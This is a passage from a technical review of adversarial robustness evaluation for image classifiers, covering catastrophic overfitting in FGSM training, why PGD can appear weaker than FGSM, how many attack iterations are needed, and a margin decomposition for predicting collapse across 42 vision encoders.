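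Shortening the step slightly lets FGSM training work at only slightly larger perturbations. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255, and at 10/255 the FGSM-RS network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Results near such a limit can be erratic. For FGSM-RS at 8/255 on the same architecture, Mehouachi and Jabari list 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack in one table and 0.00% under PGD in another, so the two figures can't describe the same trained networks.

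N-FGSM adds more noise than FGSM-RS, up to 2ε per feature, and doesn't project back into the ε-ball. Training then covers points at many distances from the clean image, some outside the perturbation budget, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to one endpoint. In Mehouachi and Jabari's AutoAttack tests at ε = 12/255, training with N-FGSM gave 30.17% accuracy, compared with 0% for FGSM-RS.

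GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. This keeps the loss surface nearly linear, so the unmodified FGSM step remains a good attack. The penalty requires extra gradient computations. In a 2026 benchmark that Mehouachi and Jabari used, GradAlign took 2.81 times as long as FGSM training, while PGD training took 3.5 times as long. Whether GradAlign prevents collapse depends on the settings. It did in its developers' experiments, but all three of Zhao and colleagues' training runs at 16/255 collapsed.

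### Recent remedies

Mehouachi and Jabari change the shape of the step. They noticed that training collapsed under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2, and used a one-step attack that lies between the two:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left|\frac{g}{\|g\|_q}\right|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

With $q = 1$ this is FGSM, and with $q = 2$ it is a step along the gradient itself. For values in between, features with small gradients move less than the others. The method chooses $q$ for each image according to how concentrated the gradient is, measured partly by the participation ratio $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is 3,072 if all features have equally large gradients and close to 1 if a single feature dominates. When one feature dominates, FGSM still moves all the others by the full ε, in directions that a little noise could reverse.

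In the benchmark, the method had 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 37.28% for FGSM training, and took only 2% longer. Adding a noisy start and a penalty on differences between the model's outputs at the start and end of the step raised accuracy to 49.62%.

Mehouachi and Jabari then ran a control with the same additions but an ordinary FGSM step. On two of three random seeds it worked almost as well, at 49.34%. On the third, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% partway through training. A developer who trained a model this way only once could easily have concluded that the method was stable. Mehouachi and Jabari's own method also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 when used without the additions.

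Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a certain answer whenever an input contains a trigger. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for the correct class, an explanation similar to the one given for label leaking ten years earlier. To test this, they penalised perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class. With this penalty, at a perturbation size of 16/255, FGSM-RS finished training with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of zero.

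The result fits the backdoor account, but the penalty could have worked in some other way. In the collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with each class having its own trigger. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

They also tried remedies for backdoors. Retraining a collapsed network briefly on clean images often restored its robustness, but the network tended to collapse again. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average kept all three training runs stable.

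Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step length in SORA. Training already computes the gradient before the step, $g$, and could give the gradient after it, $g'$, at almost no extra cost. The cosine between them, which they call PertAlign, began to drop about 50 batches of images before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. SORA uses the same two gradients to estimate where the loss peaks:

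$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1},$$

up to a maximum of 2ε, where $\alpha_0$ is a fixed trial step. If the slope has halved after a step of 0.02, the peak should be at 0.04. In the collapsed one-feature model above, the slope does halve by δ = 0.02, and the lowest score is indeed at 0.04. In practice, SORA averages the estimate over earlier batches and moves each feature by a random amount between zero and $\alpha^*$.

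On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM reached 1.90% and plain FGSM training 0.42%. The other methods used published settings, mostly developed on other datasets, but Teymourian and colleagues report that searching for better settings either failed or hurt accuracy elsewhere. So a remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail completely on a new kind of image.

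### Why the remedies don't rescue one-step tests

One-step training can now produce models nearly as robust as those from PGD training. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the best one-step method reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best version of PGD training reached 50.49% but took more than twice as long.

But every figure in that argument comes from an iterative attack or AutoAttack. The benchmark also uses ten-step PGD on held-out images to select which checkpoint of each network to keep. Choosing by FGSM accuracy could have kept collapsed networks, because in both runs in the table of collapses, FGSM accuracy is about twice as high after the collapse as before it.

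FGSM is a reasonable test when the loss surface stays nearly linear, but a tester can't tell from the FGSM result whether it does. The first collapsed network had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM, though its true robust accuracy was zero. Low accuracy under FGSM still shows that a model is fragile.

Even ten-step PGD may only be enough to detect a collapse, not to measure robustness accurately. Zhao and colleagues' network with the weight penalty had 46.81% accuracy under FGSM, 36.21% under ten-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack.

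A one-step test also saves little computation compared with the amount used in training. Training with FGSM for thirty passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 3 million gradient computations. Testing with ten-step PGD on the 10,000 test images takes 100,000, or about 3% as many.

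## Why PGD can look weaker than FGSM at the same budget

PGD exposed the collapsed networks because it searched points that FGSM's single step had jumped over. In some published tests, however, models lose more accuracy under FGSM than under PGD at the same ε. The sanity tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend include checking that an iterative attack does better than a one-step attack and that a larger budget brings more successes. If a result fails either check, they suspect a problem with the attack.

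PGD with one step of size ε from the clean input is FGSM, so PGD with the best settings can't do worse than FGSM at the same budget. If PGD does worse in a test, the tester chose poor settings for this model or made a mistake in the code, and the result doesn't show that the model resists iterative attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat PGD looking weaker than FGSM as a possible symptom of gradient masking, because distorted gradients can trap an iterative attack at a local optimum. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on distorted gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. But PGD can also look weaker on ordinary models with no defence, usually for a much simpler reason.

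### How far PGD can move

Each PGD step moves a feature by at most α, and the projection can only bring it back towards its clean value. After $T$ steps from a clean start, the change to any feature therefore satisfies

$$|\delta_i| \le \min(\varepsilon,\ \alpha T).$$

FGSM moves every feature by the full ε, unless the gradient for that feature is zero or the feature reaches the edge of the valid range. If PGD's step size α times its number of steps T is less than ε, PGD searches only the smaller threat set with budget αT.

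With ε = 0.30, α = 0.01 and T = 10, PGD's ten steps can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the 0.30 that FGSM moves it. In the three-feature linear model introduced earlier, where the absolute weights add up to 3.5, FGSM lowers the score by 1.05 and PGD by at most 0.35. An input with a score of 0.6 therefore falls to −0.45 under FGSM and is misclassified, but under PGD it falls only to 0.25 and is still classified correctly.

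With these settings the projection has no effect at any budget above 0.10, so PGD produces the same altered input at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The measured robustness curve is flat from ε = αT onward, however fragile the model is to larger perturbations.

A fixed step size can distort comparisons between models. The first of the two five-image models compared earlier had distances of 0, 3, 7, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of 1/255 and finds every error within its reach of 10/255. It correctly measures 40% accuracy at 8/255, but it also measures 40% at 24/255, where the true figure is zero. The first model's normalised area up to 20/255 rises from 42% to 50%. The second model's distances were all 10/255 or less, so its area stays at 33%, and the first model's lead grows from 9 points to 17.

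A random start makes the condition stricter. A feature may begin at the wrong edge of the budget and have to cross its full width, so PGD needs αT ≥ 2ε to be sure of reaching the right edge. On a linear model with many features and uniform random starts, the average movement in the useful direction is

$$\alpha T - \frac{(\alpha T)^2}{4\varepsilon} \qquad \text{for } \alpha T \le 2\varepsilon.$$

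In the example with ε = 0.30 this comes to about 0.092, slightly less than the 0.10 from a clean start.

Common software makes the mistake easy. In torchattacks, a popular Python library of attacks, PGD by default uses a random start and ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. That works well at 8/255, but the step size is a fixed number. If a tester changes only the budget, the formula gives the following for a linear model:

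| Budget ε | αT divided by ε | Average share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 1.25 | 86% |
| 32/255 | 0.63 | 53% |

FGSM uses 100% in every row, so it would overtake PGD at the larger budgets.

### A measured case in cybersecurity

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found FGSM stronger than PGD, then varied the step size to learn why. They attacked a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They trained one version to recognise phishing links and another to detect network intrusions, using 82,332 traffic records with 43 features from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They rescaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.30 allows each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

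The robustness index summarises each test as the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, which is the normalised area under the robustness curve. A lower index means a stronger attack. With PGD at ten steps of 0.01, the index on phishing links was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. On UNSW-NB15, it was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD.

For the step-size experiment, they kept T = 10 and tried five values of α. These are the UNSW-NB15 results:

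| Attack | Step size α | Farthest reach αT | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | – | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD is weaker than FGSM in the three rows where αT is below 0.30 and stronger in the two rows where αT is above 0.30. Changing α moved the index by about ten points on the same network with the same number of steps.

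PGD barely worked at the smallest step size. Its index of 0.776 is slightly above the network's reported clean accuracy of 77.4%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same records. Rajhans and Khawarev say that they used 300 test records for the main results and the full test set for the step-size experiment, but elsewhere they say that they always ran FGSM and PGD on the full set. It is therefore safer to compare figures within the table than to compare them with the earlier ones.

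### The paper's explanation

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weaker performance to the projection. They argue that at ε = 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the budget, and repeated clipping keeps PGD from reaching the boundary. For ε = 0.30, they write that 10 × 0.01 equals ε, so PGD can use its full budget and match FGSM.

Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD can use the full budget when ε is small but falls behind FGSM at the six of the ten tested budgets that exceed 0.10. At ε = 0.033, three steps move a feature by 0.03. The fourth would take it to 0.04, but the projection puts it at the boundary, 0.033. At ε = 0.30, the feature can still move only 0.10, well short of the boundary.

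The paper's own experiment is also evidence against the clipping explanation. The attack was strongest with α = 0.10, where the projection clips at every budget tested. If clipping weakened the attack, it should have been weakest at this setting.

The limit αT applies to any kind of data, although they say the problem is specific to tabular data with standardised features. Mądry and colleagues used the same α = 0.01 and ε = 0.30 on images of digits, but with 40 steps, which gives αT = 0.40. In the census-record tests described earlier, which also measured ε in standard deviations, PGD could travel 2ε and was never weaker than FGSM.

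The limit on distance may not explain the whole pattern. With α = 0.02, PGD is too short of distance to reach the full budget only when ε is above 0.20, which is the case for three of the ten budgets. For this alone to explain the drop in the index from 0.724 to 0.679 when α rises to 0.05, accuracy at those three budgets would have to differ by about 16 points on average, which is a lot given that the shortfall is at most a third of the budget. Some features probably also fell short at smaller budgets because their gradients changed sign between steps.

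### Why ε/T is too small a step

Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting α = ε/T separately for each budget. This fixes the worst cases, since at ε = 0.30 the step becomes 0.03 and ten steps can just reach the boundary. But, like the ten steps of 1.6/255 in the transfer tests, it leaves no steps to spare. If $k$ of the $T$ steps go the opposite way, a feature that starts at its clean value ends at

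$$\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{2k}{T}\right).$$

If each of ten steps had an independent 10% chance of going the wrong way, only about 35% of features would reach the boundary. With a random start, PGD would use only 75% of the budget on average, even on a linear model, where gradient signs never change. At the two smallest non-zero budgets in the study, the remedy shortens the total distance PGD can travel.

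The basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016 also had few spare steps. At budgets (ε) of 16 and above, on the 0–255 scale, it ran for ε + 4 steps of size 1, so a pixel value that took more than two steps in the wrong direction could not reach the edge of the allowed range. Above ε = 48 the attack stopped getting stronger, while accuracy under FGSM kept falling, to almost zero at 128. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM's large perturbations destroy the image, so the shortage of steps is at most part of the reason FGSM looks stronger.

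Mądry and colleagues used a larger step when they tested their networks at many budgets. They took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, so αT was 2.5ε at every ε. A feature can then reach the right edge in 40 steps from a clean start or 80 from the wrong edge, and the attack still has steps left to move along the boundary. The equivalent for ten steps is α = ε/4, or 0.075 at ε = 0.30, which lies between the two step sizes that beat FGSM in the cybersecurity study. With ten steps of this size, a feature can still reach the right edge from a clean start even if three early steps go the wrong way.

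The remaining distance matters because PGD's advantage may appear only near the boundary of the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines from five clean images to their FGSM and PGD versions. Close to the clean image, the loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM version, but near the boundary it was always higher towards the PGD versions. A PGD attack that stops a third of the way to the boundary may therefore never reach the region where its direction gives a higher loss than FGSM's.

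The loss may peak inside the budget, so reaching the boundary isn't a goal in itself. This is why Auto-PGD shrinks its steps during the run.

### Other ways to lose to one step

When steps are too large, PGD can jump back and forth over the inputs that the model misclassifies. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle on images that resist the attack, because the projection keeps pushing it back. Their method stops as soon as it detects a cycle, since further iterations can't change the outcome, and this saves up to 96% of the computation. A smaller step size might help in this case, whereas an αT that is too small calls for a larger step size or more iterations.

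A related mistake is to return the last point instead of the best one. In the earlier overshooting example, the correct class's score is 0.5 − 40δ + 500δ², and the budget and step size are both 0.05. The first step leads to δ = 0.05, where the score is −0.25 and the model misclassifies the input. The slope is positive there, so the second step goes back to δ = 0, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. A ten-step run therefore ends at the clean input and fails, although a nine-step run would have succeeded. If PGD had kept its first success, it could not have done worse than FGSM here, because its first step is the FGSM step.

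*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2022) found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including torchattacks. In its rerun of one defence's original test, PGD found and then discarded a valid adversarial input on 23% of images. The figure for another defence was 33%.

Vanishing gradients can also make PGD look weaker than FGSM. PGD can enter a flat region after a few small steps and stay there, while FGSM crosses the region in one step. Some versions of PGD also step in proportion to the raw gradient instead of its sign. If the gradient is tiny, their steps are tiny too, but FGSM still moves every feature by ε. A gradient of exactly zero at the clean input stops both attacks, so it can't make FGSM look stronger.

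The remaining causes are mistakes in the code or the counting. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes both kinds in the DEEPSEC benchmark. For an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, but Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC reported 75.6% for the basic iterative method and 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had found 100%. PGD still beat FGSM, so the first sanity test would have missed these errors. The second would have revealed a problem, because another DEEPSEC table shows attacks succeeding less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.

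DEEPSEC's counting error made a one-step attack look stronger than its iterative version. Against a PGD-trained network, the one-step attack towards the least likely class had a success rate of 39%, and the iterative version 16.3%. But DEEPSEC calculated the first rate from the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, and the second from all 1,000. The one-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163. Both were transfer attacks, where FGSM can also outperform iterative attacks for other reasons, as in the malware study.

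### Diagnosing a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic indicators of such failures, which the tester checks in a set order. Before the full attack, the tester checks a few images for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute, which call for a substitute gradient. The tester then checks whether the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the image. If it does, the remedy is to average gradients over random changes to the image.

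After the attack, the third indicator detects adversarial inputs that the attack found but did not return. The fourth fires if the best loss was still improving at the end, meaning that the last ten iterations accounted for at least 1% of its total change. The fifth detects inputs that fool a substitute model but not the target. If none of these explains the failure, the tester removes the perturbation budget and runs the attack again. Adversarial inputs certainly exist without a budget, so if the attack still fails, it is stuck and probably needs a different loss.

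The fourth indicator would detect a step size that is too small. On a linear loss, an attack that never reaches the boundary makes 10% of its total progress in the last ten of 100 steps, far above the threshold. But in a ten-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so the indicator fires whenever the attack makes any progress.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of several defences on 100 images each and then corrected the faults:

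| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| Detector-based defence | Raw gradient steps, too few iterations | 77% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, too few iterations | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, too few iterations | 32% | 0% |

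None of the indicators fired on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, which is the correct result. The sixth indicator may be too sensitive. It fired on at least two of ten images for each of six other published defences, five of them from RobustBench, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck when perturbation size is unlimited may still search effectively when it is limited to 8/255, so the indicator firing is a reason to test further but doesn't show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

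Passing the sanity tests is weak evidence too. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences on which PGD beat FGSM, but the measured robustness was still too high because one part of the loss dominated the gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds noise to a network's parameters. The defence showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs, one of which is a one-step attack beating an iterative one, but it failed against an attack that averaged gradients over the noise.

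### Checks in order

When PGD leaves higher accuracy than FGSM, a tester can work through the following checks, starting with those that need the least computation.

1. Confirm that both attacks ran on the same images and that both results treat clean errors in the same way. Until the cause is clear, count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.
2. Calculate αT/ε at every budget. It should be at least 1 from a clean start and 2 from a random one, and 2.5 leaves some room for reversals.
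3. Measure how far the features actually moved. If none of them comes near ε on any image, the steps are too small or the code doesn't use the gradient's sign.
4. Make the attack keep any success it finds along the way.
5. Run both attacks on a linear two-class model. If PGD can travel far enough, the two should give the same result, and any difference beyond rounding points to a bug.
6. Plot the loss against the iteration number for a few images. If it is still rising at the end, increase α or T. If it jumps up and down, reduce α. If it is flat from the start, check for zero gradients and try another loss. Doubling T is a further test of whether the attack has finished.
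7. Repeat the attack on a similar model without the defence. If FGSM still does better there, the defence isn't the cause.
8. If the reversal appears only on the defended model, suspect gradient masking and try random restarts, transfer attacks and an attack that uses no gradients.

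## How many iterations an attack needs

An attack with a well-chosen step size can still stop too early. PGD has converged for an image when further steps no longer change the result. The number of steps this takes varies between models and images, and evaluators can't calculate it in advance, so they have to find it by testing.

### Doubling the number of steps

The usual test is to run the attack with $T$ steps and again with $2T$. If accuracy is lower in the second run, $T$ steps were too few. With a fixed step size, the same starting points and an attack that keeps any adversarial example it finds, the longer run repeats the shorter one and then continues, so accuracy cannot rise. This isn't guaranteed when the step size depends on $T$. Auto-PGD with 200 steps takes a different path from Auto-PGD with 100, and it may fail on a few images where the shorter run succeeded.

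An evaluator who records the step at which each image first fails can read off the accuracy at every $T$ from one long run. Suppose four of five images fail at steps 2, 3, 9 and 150, and the fifth never fails. Accuracy is 40% after 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, but 20% after 160. An evaluator who stopped at 20 steps because doubling from 10 changed nothing would report twice the accuracy found at 160 steps. Continuing for several doublings is safer, at least on some of the surviving images.

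Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the number of steps to failure for three versions of one small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 images per version. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at widely scattered steps, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 withstood all 20 steps on most images. Durgule argues that failure steps separate the models better than the average loss, which was similar for the two adversarially trained networks. But their robust accuracies at ε = 0.1 were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. The 60-point gap that Durgule cites is at ε = 0.2, so it is little evidence against loss curves measured at 0.1. The study is mainly an illustration, because it covers only one dataset and one small network design.

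The loss can show that an attack run is unfinished before the model misclassifies the image. Pintor and colleagues' indicator flags unfinished runs, so the evaluator can rerun the attack on only those images. It flagged 74% of images in the original 50-step test of the detector-based defence, but only 1% after they doubled the steps and corrected the step length. When they increased the steps from 10 to 100 against the ensemble defence, its accuracy fell to zero.

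An attack can converge slowly even on a network with no defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Against five steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this network had 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. Against 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with weight decay was below 0.1%. A researcher who used only five steps could have concluded that weight decay gives a little robustness.

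More steps don't help if the loss has no usable gradient. The evaluator then needs a different loss, such as the one Croce and Hein introduced.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case of a defence that failed under longer attacks dates from 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the loss used in adversarial training:

$$c\,\big\|z(x) - z(x')\big\|_2^2 ,$$

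where $z(x)$ is the list of logits for a clean image, $x'$ is the version of the image that the attack produced during training, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that a network should see the two versions as similar, not merely give them the same label.

PGD training with the added penalty had a reported accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet under white-box attacks at 16/255, compared with 3.9% for PGD training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks were targeted at particular wrong labels. None took more than ten steps, and the largest step was 2/255, so PGD's steps could add up to at most 1.25 times the perturbation budget.

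The penalty is small if the network gives similar logits throughout the threat set, but also if the attack used in training gets stuck at a harmless point, as it may on the misleading bumps that FGSM training can produce.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that the developers had released. The released test code used 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy at 16/255 fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

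Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. The surface was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack generally needed more steps, but it still succeeded. The defence had made adversarial inputs slower to find without removing them. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore compares two different networks.

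In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) compared short and long attacks on the same networks. One was another network released by Kannan and colleagues, for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a method from Kannan and colleagues' paper that penalises large logits and takes less computation. The table shows accuracy under three versions of PGD, with perturbations of up to 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for the other datasets on the 0–255 scale.

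| Dataset and training | Short runs, one start | Long runs, one start | Long runs, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

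On MNIST, the short runs had 40 steps and the long ones 200, and the last column used 10,000 starts. On the other datasets, the short runs had 10 steps and the long ones 400, and the last column used 100 starts. On Tiny ImageNet, the network with logit pairing was 6 points ahead of the adversarially trained one under the short attack but 13 points behind it under the strongest attack.

The long runs also used larger steps, so the drop from the first column to the second isn't due to iterations alone. Only the number of starts changes between the second and third columns.

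Logit pairing did better on the smaller datasets. An MNIST network trained with it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, slightly more than the adversarially trained network in the table. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the network was really robust or the attack, even with 10,000 starts, could not search the loss surface properly.

### Why restarts can't replace iterations

A hundred runs of ten steps require as many gradient computations as one run of 1,000 steps, but they search differently. Let $p_T$ be the chance that a run of $T$ steps from a random start fools the model on a given image. With $r$ independent starts, the chance of at least one success is

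$$1 - (1 - p_T)^r .$$

If every route to an error takes at least 60 steps, $p_{10}$ is zero, and no number of ten-step runs will find the error. By contrast, in the earlier one-feature model whose slope led away from the errors, most runs stayed stuck no matter how many steps they took, so only new starts could help.

The MNIST network with logit squeezing had both problems. Even with 200 large steps, an attack from one starting point left the network with 39.0% accuracy. For a related network, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images. On some of these images, only runs from good starting points reached a loss of 2.3. Above that loss, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability and the attack has succeeded. If one start in 1,000 works, ten starts find an error about 1% of the time, while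 10,000 starts almost always do. But 10,000 runs of 200 steps take two million gradient computations per image, far too many for routine testing.

A better starting point can partly replace both. Lee and Chandrakasan used two gradient computations to find a direction in which the loss curves sharply, then started PGD there. For the same total computation, this lowered the accuracy of their network trained with excessive weight decay from 7.11% to 4.82% with one method and to 3.60% with another.

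### Ten steps against 200 on 42 encoders

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, found an even larger effect in networks not trained as defences. They froze the weights of 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each one for 100 ImageNet classes.

Every encoder was attacked on the same 994 images with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.25, first with 10 PGD steps and then with 200. Both attacks used five starts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and kept the most harmful result. Survival is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that were still classified correctly after it.

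The survival rate for ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, fell from 60.1% after 10 steps to 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained on unlabeled images, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all the encoders, more than a third of the images that survived 10 steps failed at 200.

Most of ViT-B/16's drop in survival came early. Survival was about 17% after 50 steps, in a test with twice as many starts, and 5.9% after 500. Part of the drop may be due to how far the attack could move, because ten steps of ε/10 from a clean start can only just reach the edge of the budget, but the runs with steps of ε/4 could move farther than they needed to.

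The longer attack used twenty times as many steps and increased GPU time from 2.15 to 41.03 hours. An appendix describes these figures as a range across encoders, but GPU time rose by nearly the same factor as the number of steps, so the longer attack seems to explain the difference better.

### Splitting the margin into parts

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the ten-step results already contained a sign of the later collapse. For each image, they take the wrong class with the highest logit before the attack, $k$, and follow the correct class's lead over it:

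$$G(u) = z_y(u) - z_k(u).$$

The clean margin is $M = G(x)$. The predicted drop $A$ is how far one attack step would lower the margin if the model were exactly linear. For an ℓ2 budget, $A = \varepsilon\|\nabla G(x)\|_2$. The actual drop from that step is $D_1$, and $D_T$ is the largest drop found with $T$ steps, including the one-step result.

Dividing by $A$ gives three coordinates:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{A}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{A - D_1}{A}, \qquad \rho_T = \frac{D_T - D_1}{A}.$$

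The margin slack λ is the clean margin measured in predicted drops. The shortfall κ is the part of the predicted drop that the single step failed to deliver. The drift ρ is the extra drop that the iterative attack found. The definitions give $M = \lambda A$, $D_1 = (1-\kappa)A$ and $D_T - D_1 = \rho_T A$, so the margin left after the attack is

$$M - D_T = M - D_1 - (D_T - D_1) = A\,(\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_T).$$

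Dividing by $A$ once more gives the normalised margin,

$$m = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho ,$$

and the image survives if $m$ is positive.

For example, an image with a clean margin of 6 and a predicted drop of 4 has λ = 1.5. If the single step lowers the margin by 3.2 instead of 4, then κ = 0.2.

| Attack | Drop in margin | Margin left | ρ | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.7 | Survives |
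| 10 steps | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Survives |
| 200 steps | 6.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | Fails |

Only ρ changes with the number of steps. An image that survives ten steps fails later if its drift grows by at least its remaining $m$. Here, the remaining $m$ was 0.2 and the drift grew by 0.3, so the image failed.

### Why survival didn't predict the collapse

Huang and colleagues compared rankings of the encoders using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Survival after ten steps had a correlation of −0.006 with the points lost between 10 and 200 steps. The median drift after ten steps had a correlation of +0.811. These are eight of the encoders:

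| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Points lost by 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

Survival depends only on whether $m$ is positive, and $m$ can be positive for different reasons. Suppose two images both have λ = 1.2 and, after ten steps, $m$ = 0.2. The first has κ = ρ = 0, and the second has κ = ρ = 0.8. On the first image, the model behaved as if it were linear, so the single step found the full drop and further steps added nothing. On the second, the single step produced only a fifth of the predicted drop, and PGD found the rest by turning away from the initial gradient. Because PGD gained so much by turning, it is likely to gain more on the second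 image if it runs for more than ten steps.

Real images behaved the same way. On one encoder, Huang and colleagues matched images on both λ and the difference between ρ and κ. Among these, 11 of the 12 with low shortfall and low drift survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of the 18 where both were high. On five encoders, they then extended the attack to 500 steps for images that had survived 200. None of the 478 images with low shortfall and low drift failed, but 79 of the 283 with high values of both did, so 200 steps were not enough for every image either.

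The correlation was +0.882 on 11 further encoders and +0.819 under an ℓ∞ budget. However, many of the 42 encoders belong to the same families, and an interval that allows for this runs from +0.42 to +0.95. Survival here means only that the correct class stayed ahead of its original closest rival, though letting the rival change made little difference to the correlation (+0.797).

The coordinates can also show what a repair changed. Huang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with two methods. One, which makes the loss more linear, reduced drift by 0.49 and raised margin slack by 0.08. The other, which is built on the coordinates, reduced drift by only 0.34 but raised slack by 0.40, and it improved survival at 50 steps more (by 33.3 points, compared with 27.9). Both fine-tuned networks still lost more than 35 points between 10 and 200 steps.

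Four encoders with robust training lost nothing more when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps. Their margin slack was at least 4 higher than that of ordinary encoders with similar designs, so the attack was far from succeeding. The ℓ∞ budget in this study, 0.375/255, is less than a tenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Ten steps may therefore be too few for such encoders at the budgets at which their developers claim robustness.

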